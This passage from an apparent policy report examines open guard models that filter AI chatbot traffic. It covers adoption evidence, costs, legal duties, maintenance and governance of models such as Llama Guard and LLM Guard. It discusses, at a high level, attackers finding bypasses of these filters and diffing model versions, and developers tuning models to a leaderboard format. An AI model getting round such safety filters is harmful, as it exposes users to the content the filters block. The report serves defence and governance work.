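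Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, about practices in 2024. The 110 respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Their top three requests were, in order, better safety tests, automated searches for weaknesses, and better guardrails. When asked what they used, some respondents named IBM's Granite Guardian or their own internal tools.

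Survey respondents who wanted better guardrails may already run guard models and find them inadequate, or they may have none. Respondents were also unusually likely to know about guard models, because Meta and IBM, which both make them, led the alliance's work on safety. The survey is therefore a poor way to estimate how many ordinary deployers run guard models.

Studies of application code could provide more direct evidence. PeaTMOSS, a dataset that links models on Hugging Face to the GitHub projects that use them, would let researchers search for projects that load a guard model. They would then need to check whether each project acts on the model's verdict, because some may load it only in a demonstration or a test. This method would miss private code, which probably includes most commercial products. Package downloads don't solve that problem, since people kept installing LLM Guard long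 after its last release.

### Reasons for going without

Neither survey reports why developers decide against a guard model. Other evidence suggests several plausible reasons, though not how common each one is.

Delay and cost are the easiest to quantify. Panchal and colleagues ran each model on one high-end consumer graphics card, one image at a time. At those speeds, one card running the Falcons.ai classifier could check a million uploads, a day's worth for a large website, in about two hours. ShieldGemma 2 would need about 13 cards running all day, and LlavaGuard about 48. Batching images would reduce these numbers, but a small website would still have good reason to choose the cheaper Falcons.ai classifier or use none at all.

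For large platforms, Replicate's *Detect NSFW content* recommends a two-stage check like OpenAI's, with a fast image filter followed by a stronger model such as Llama Guard 3-8B. This saves money, but the second model can't recover images the filter missed, so if the filter catches 41% of unsafe images, the whole system can't catch more than 41%. Llama Guard 3-8B also accepts only text, so it couldn't recheck the images.

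SlashData found that developers using open models struggled most with deployment and scaling, maintenance and updates, and infrastructure, while few complained about the models' performance. A guard model adds a second model to run and update. The share running open models in production hardly varied with company size, from 53% to 57%, although large companies would presumably find it easier to run and update a second model. The share running closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at the largest companies.

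A hosted filter avoids much of this work. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes services such as OpenAI's moderation tool and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as efficient and suitable for general use, but often opaque and weak on content that depends on context. These services also require deployers to send their users' messages to another company. Mozilla reports that cost and privacy were developers' top reasons for choosing models. For filters, these may conflict, because a hosted filter may be cheaper for a small deployer but requires giving up some privacy.

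False alarms could also deter deployers. In the UnsafeBench test, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged about nine in ten safe images, which would make it useless on a website that hosts fashion photos or art. Other deployers may disagree with a model's policy. In the audit of training-data filters, 22.8% of the sentences flagged by Qwen3Guard but not by the filters fell under "politically sensitive topics", which a political discussion forum would be unlikely to want to block.

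Finally, a deployer may rely on the main model alone to refuse harmful requests. This can be reasonable, since most of the malicious prompts in Mishra and colleagues' test led to no harmful reply. But the deployer would have no second check when the main model fails, and people can retrain an open model to refuse less.

### Legal duties

Respondents to the AI Alliance survey named legal concerns, chiefly about the European Union's AI Act, as their main reason for caring about safety. The Act doesn't require everyone who deploys an open model to run a guard model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safety measure, but that part of the code is meant for the makers of the most powerful models.

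Some laws set requirements that a guard model could help meet. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Operators could use a guard model or another method for this.

China comes closest to requiring a filter. Its 2023 rules make companies that offer generative AI to the public responsible for the content the AI produces. A related technical standard calls for checking users' input with methods such as keyword lists and classification models. A company could follow the standard with a closed service or its own classifier, so even China doesn't require companies to run an open guard model.

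### The missing figure

Nobody knows what share of deployers run an open guard model, even to the nearest ten percentage points. Some do, and a few hosted services could account for much of the use, but the evidence doesn't show whether running one is normal practice or limited mainly to large companies and safety specialists.

A survey could cheaply measure how many developers who run an open model in production use a separate model to check prompts or replies. The SlashData and Mozilla survey included about 600 developers who ran an open model in production. If they were a random sample, asking them this question would have given the share to within about four percentage points. Follow-up questions could establish which checking model and version developers run, who hosts it, whether it blocks flagged messages or only logs them, and why the other developers don't use one.

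Companies could also publish data on the use of particular models. Hugging Face sells publishers anonymised records of individual requests as an extra feature of its most expensive plan. Falcons.ai could use these records to report how many separate users made the 90.5 million downloads, and whether a few of them caused the later fall. Cloudflare, Replicate and NVIDIA could report how many customers run each guard model and how many messages or images they check. Request records do not cover private copies, and customer counts do not cover people who run a model on their own hardware, so neither could replace the survey.

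## What lasting stewardship would need

Perspective API closes at the end of this month without a successor. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor. They had in mind researchers who use classifiers to measure toxicity, but most of the list also applies to guard models that block messages as people send them.

### Ten requirements

Five of the requirements are technical:

- Reproducibility: maintainers record the model, dataset and metric behind every result and give each release a version number that others can cite.
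- Validity: they state what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where its results stop applying.
- Context: the tool takes into account who is speaking, who the target is and what came before.
- Uncertainty: the score reflects how much people agree about a text, instead of how confident the model is.
- Languages: maintainers test each supported language and publish its results separately.

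The other five concern governance:

- Independence: the tool is open source, no company controls it, and nobody uses it to grade models that it helped to train.
- Transparency: outsiders can inspect the weights, the training data, the labelling rules and information about the labellers.
- Legitimacy: affected communities help to define the harm, and maintainers record where people disagree.
- Accountability: independent auditors keep checking the tool, and maintainers publish the findings and what they changed in response.
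- Sustainability: several institutions pay, so that the work slows down if one leaves but doesn't end.

Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that meets both of the first two requirements. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let deployers define harm in the prompt, but people track prompt versions no better than Jigsaw tracked its models. Hartmann and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of meeting all ten requirements. They acknowledge that the list mainly reflects researchers' priorities and may leave out those of moderators and affected communities.

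### What a live filter changes

Most of the list carries over to live filtering. Deployers would have seen WildGuard's near-total failure in Tamil if results had been reported separately for each language. Legitimacy matters even more, because a classifier mistake that would distort a finding in a study can silence a person in a live filter. Reproducibility needs a small adjustment, since a researcher may want the same version for ten years but a deployer usually wants the latest one. A maintainer should therefore keep old versions available for study and mark them as unsuitable for live use.

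Some of the requirements are less suitable. If a score shows that 60% of people find a joke offensive, moderators still don't know whether their own rules forbid it. Using context means reading earlier messages and knowing who sent them, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that this involves collecting more personal data about people who are already vulnerable. Disclosing all the training data could also reveal attacks that still work. A maintainer could publish ordinary examples immediately and hold back attack examples until most deployers have a fix.

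Live filters also need faster fixes. Suppose a site receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, and a new trick gets 10% of them past a filter that would otherwise have caught them. If a fix arrives after a week, 700 messages get through, compared with about 27,000 if the site waits nine months for the next version, as deployers did between Llama Guard 3 and 4. Retraining may take longer than a week, so the maintainer should also be able to send out a stopgap, such as a text pattern to block or a new sentence for the policy.

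People who discover a bypass need a private way to report it. A public bug tracker is fine for false alarms, but attackers could read about a working bypass there before deployers had any protection. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can run the old and new weights side by side and look for messages on which the verdict has changed. This puts deployers who update late in more danger than before. Warning registered deployers a few days before the release would help, although every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

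Finally, deployers need notice before a maintainer retires a model. In *Launching ROOST*, François says Discord supported ROOST partly because it had once lost access to Smyte, an outside safety tool. An open guard model keeps running after its retirement, so the notice should state when fixes will end and which model the maintainer recommends instead.

### How five maintainers compare

"Unknown" in this table means a lack of evidence either way.

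| | Meta (Llama Guard) | OpenAI with ROOST (gpt-oss-safeguard) | GovTech (LionGuard) | Protect AI (LLM Guard) | Jigsaw (Perspective API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions | Yes | One release so far | Yes | Yes, until 2025 | No |
| Public training data | No | No | 8% of texts | No | Partly |
| Outside say over categories | Through MLCommons, but Meta decides | Deployers write the policy | GovTech staff write them | Unknown | Jigsaw defined them |
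| Independent testing | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Error reporting | General channels | Public forums | Invites feedback | Closed | Took feedback from researchers |
| Several funders | No | ROOST yes, the model no | No | No | No |
| Handover plan | Unknown | Unknown for the model | Unknown | None; archived | None announced |

ROOST has several funders, but gpt-oss-safeguard depends on OpenAI alone. OpenAI commits in *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* to using feedback from ROOST's community in future releases. It directs questions to the model's Hugging Face pages and accepts reports of bugs in its own sample code on GitHub, but it doesn't help users debug copies they run themselves.

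ROOST holds office hours every two weeks where deployers can talk to the makers of its partner models. Those makers commit to releasing weights for free, collecting feedback and helping people use the models. ROOST's summary of these commitments doesn't include a deadline for fixes or a requirement that makers give notice before they stop work.

ROOST has a better arrangement for its own software. It publicly names each project's maintainers and can replace any who become inactive. A new maintainer could start fixing Coop, ROOST's moderation tool, straight away, but would struggle to fix gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI hasn't released the examples and expert labels it used to train the model.

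LLM Guard had numbered versions and a permissive licence, but its users still lost their maintainer. The measures in the last two rows of the table would have helped them, but no maintainer in the table has a clear "yes" for both.

### Projects that outlived their first owner

Meta has handed over important projects before, including Dynabench, which went to MLCommons. On Dynabench, people write examples to fool a model, and researchers use those examples to test other models. MLCommons dates Dynabench's launch to 2018, while Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) dates its release to 2020. By the time MLCommons took over, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples.

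MLCommons had its own use for Dynabench as the host of DataPerf, a competition on training data quality. Its engineers worked on the next version with existing users. Meta's old code page, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, directs all bug reports and proposed changes to the new code page, so contributors could find the project after the move. LLM Guard's PyPI page has no such link to the repaired forks.

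MLCommons later merged Dynabench and DataPerf into a single working group and still listed Dynabench among its active code projects in July 2025. The transfer therefore settled who would look after Dynabench, though the cost of doing so is unknown. Dynabench also moved towards research on datasets, which suited its new owner. A forum that depends on a guard model would need firmer guarantees that a new owner won't change the model's purpose. Dynabench was also easier to hand over because its examples were already public.

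Meta also gave up sole control of PyTorch, the software that many AI developers use to build and train models. The Linux Foundation (2022), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that PyTorch would move to a new foundation with six founding members: AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. PyTorch could then survive the departure of any one of them. The members other than Meta sell chips or computing, so they profit when PyTorch works well on their products. It is less obvious who would support guard models, since many of the people who most need a free one run small websites with little money.

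A closer precedent is ROOST's purchase of moderation software from the start-up Cove in July 2025, described in ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). ROOST believes this was the first time an independent non-profit had bought a start-up's technology to turn it into a public good.

ROOST describes buying Cove's code as the easy part. Cove had run its product as a hosted service, so ROOST had to rebuild it for organisations that wanted to run it themselves. ROOST released the first version, called Coop, in February 2026, seven months after the purchase, and version 1.0 in June. LLM Guard would have needed less rebuilding because people already ran it on their own machines, but a new owner would also have needed Protect AI's collection of attack examples.

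ROOST's budget gives some idea of what an organisation that can do this costs. At its launch, ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or about $6.8 million a year. This covers all of its work, so it is a poor estimate of the cost of maintaining one guard model. Even a well-funded steward may have to raise money again after four years, while a guard model needs upkeep for as long as people use it. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same difficulty with research grants, which usually end long before the need for maintenance does.

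### Version numbers that warn people

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, software that runs standard tests on language models. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests need versions. Three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, gave very different scores and even ranked the models differently.

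Biderman and colleagues also tested models on a science exam using two common prompt styles. Changing the style raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. A researcher who reported only the name of the exam would leave out a choice that affects how the models compare.

The harness deals with this by giving each test its own version number. Under the rules in lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, contributors raise the number whenever they make a breaking change and describe the change in the test's documentation. Researchers can then cite the version they used, which shows whether two people ran the same test but not whether the test is any good. The main requirement is skilled labour. Biderman and colleagues give no total for it, but they report that no test is trivial to implement and that they often had to ask a test's creators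 what they had intended.

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests built on the UK AI Security Institute's software, labels versions with a number and a letter, such as 2-A. According to its *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when new results may no longer be comparable with old ones. The letter changes when an update could break users' software.

Guard models could adopt this scheme with little effort. LLM Guard's last release changed how the toolkit calculates risk scores, so its number would have gone up, and deployers would have known to check their thresholds. Meta's second Prompt Guard would have needed a new letter, because Meta removed a label that some software relied on, and a new number, because Meta retrained the weights. Llama Guard 3 would also have needed both, partly because the meaning of category code S5 changed.

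### One update of a shared model

Several proposals address who might look after a shared model. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic societies (for computational linguistics, computing and communication research) to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group would oversee model versions and labelling rules, and could take custody of tools that companies retire.

*Toward Community-Governed Safety*, an essay by Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, argues that OpenAI opened its safety technology but kept private the policies and examples behind its own systems. They call for:

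- open safety tests that researchers and communities develop together
- shared taxonomies of risk and well-being
- evaluations that include social and relational harms
- governance that involves more than companies
- public registries of safeguards that communities have built
- testing that the public can take part in

The brief essay doesn't assign this work or estimate its cost. A registry is probably the most immediately useful of the six for deployers, since it would give them one place to look for new versions, known faults and maintained forks. Hugging Face, which hosts most of these models, would be well placed to run it.

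Neither proposal goes through what happens when somebody finds a mistake. Imagine that a non-profit holds a Hindi guard model, and a forum's moderators notice that it flags posts that quote a caste slur in order to condemn it. An update could go like this:

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Report the error | The forum's moderators | The forum |
| Find the cause | A salaried maintainer | The non-profit's shared fund |
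| Relabel similar posts | Hindi speakers, including people the slurs target | The shared fund |
| Retrain the model | The maintainer | The shared fund, or a company that donates computing |
| Test on unpublished posts | A university group | A separate research grant |
| Approve and release | A committee that includes deployers, then the maintainer | The shared fund |
| Notify and switch | The maintainer notifies; each deployer tests and switches | The shared fund; each deployer |

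Larger deployers would provide most of the shared fund through yearly dues, and foundations and governments would contribute the rest. No contributor should provide so much that the work would end if it left.

The moderators' report should include the posts, the model version, the scores and the threshold, with names removed. The maintainer first checks whether the new model is at fault, because the cause could be an old version or an altered policy. If the weights are the cause, three people each label 2,000 similar posts. Where they disagree, the maintainer keeps all three labels instead of just the majority's. At one post a minute, the labelling takes 100 hours in total, which would cost $1,350 at the $13.50 an hour that Tattle paid its Indian experts. The maintainer's salary would be a much larger expense.

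The university group keeps its test posts secret and runs both versions on them. Say the share of condemning posts that the model wrongly flags falls from 40% to 15%. That is a clear success, but the group also has to check whether the new model misses more real abuse. Of 1,000 abusive posts, suppose the new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 12 that the old one missed. Recall has fallen by 18 posts, or 1.8 percentage points. With $b$ new misses, $c$ new catches and $n$ posts, the margin of error is about

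$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{1000}\sqrt{42 - 0.324} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 points, so the loss is probably real. If the group had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 posts, with recall around 85%, the margin would have been about 3.1 points, too wide to detect the loss.

The committee then has to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth the extra misses. It should set a limit on extra misses before seeing the results, since people who have worked on an update for weeks will want to release it. The university group reports only totals, because a maintainer who received the posts that the model got wrong could train on them, and the test would lose its value. The group should also replace some posts every year, because a maintainer can gradually learn what the test contains even from totals.

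If the committee approves, the maintainer releases the model under a higher version number, with the test results for each category and a description of what changed. The old version stays available. The maintainer announces the release on a mailing list and in a small file that deployers' software can check automatically, without sending back any messages or usage data. Each deployer then tests the new version and resets its threshold.

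The process would start differently for a bypass. The person who found it would report it to a private address, the maintainer would send registered deployers a temporary fix, and no one would describe the bypass publicly until the new version was out.

### Objections to community stewardship

A non-profit should probably not spend scarce money on another guard model for general English moderation. Companies already compete to supply newer ones, and seven models joined ROOST's community in its first year, so a deployer whose model falls behind can switch. A shared project would also struggle to match Mistral's or OpenAI's engineers. But each switch requires new thresholds and new tests, and the next supplier may lose interest as well. Competition also does little for languages and communities that few customers pay to protect. Shared money would do more for them, or for test sets and labels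 that every company's model could use.

A common taxonomy would still be useful for models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and PolicyLM, which read each deployer's own policy and so do not all have to be trained on one list. Deployers still want good policies to start from, and ROOST's 2026 roadmap includes wider access to sample policies for particular harms, such as terrorism. Like a taxonomy, a sample policy needs an owner, a version number and corrections. Researchers also need at least one common policy to compare models, as Harsh and colleagues' unpublished prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard showed. The shared list would become an optional reference text that deployers could edit for live use.

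A public set of attack prompts saves attackers some work in finding a bypass, and results by category show them where a model is weak. But hiding the test offers limited protection, because attackers can already experiment on a private copy of the model. Developers who train for the test may be a bigger problem. Biderman and colleagues report that some people fine-tuned models to match the exact format of a popular leaderboard without improving the abilities it was meant to measure. Keeping the test posts unpublished addresses both problems, while publishing the scores gives deployers the warning they need. Images of child abuse are an exception, because the test material is itself illegal to share.

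The hardest objection to answer is that a neutral body will serve its funders' interests. MLCommons is legally a US business association and charges large companies $90,000 a year for membership. François stresses that ROOST is not a corporate membership organisation, and its founding partners include five philanthropic groups. But two of ROOST's founding companies also make models in its community.

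Model developers can influence a shared test without funding it. When people disagree about how to run a test, the maintainers of EleutherAI's harness give priority to the practices of those who train large models. Biderman and colleagues explain that these developers are hard to persuade, often withhold their models and have "substantial social and political power within the field". That is a sensible way to get everyone to use the same test, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, because the developers would be setting the standard for their own products.

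Rules can reduce funders' influence. The body could publish what each funder gives, cap any one funder's share, and bar funders from decisions about tests of their own models. If a separate grant pays for the hidden test, as in the Hindi example, a company unhappy with its score can't threaten the testers' budget. Small deployers and affected groups would need to be paid for their time in meetings, or they would stop attending before company staff did.

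These rules could still fail, and users would need a way to leave. If the weights, labels and labelling rules were public, another group could take over the model and continue from the same point. The forks of LLM Guard couldn't do this because they had only the code and the weights. A single company that maintains a guard model follows its funder's wishes completely, so even an imperfectly independent shared body would give deployers more influence than they have over Llama Guard today.
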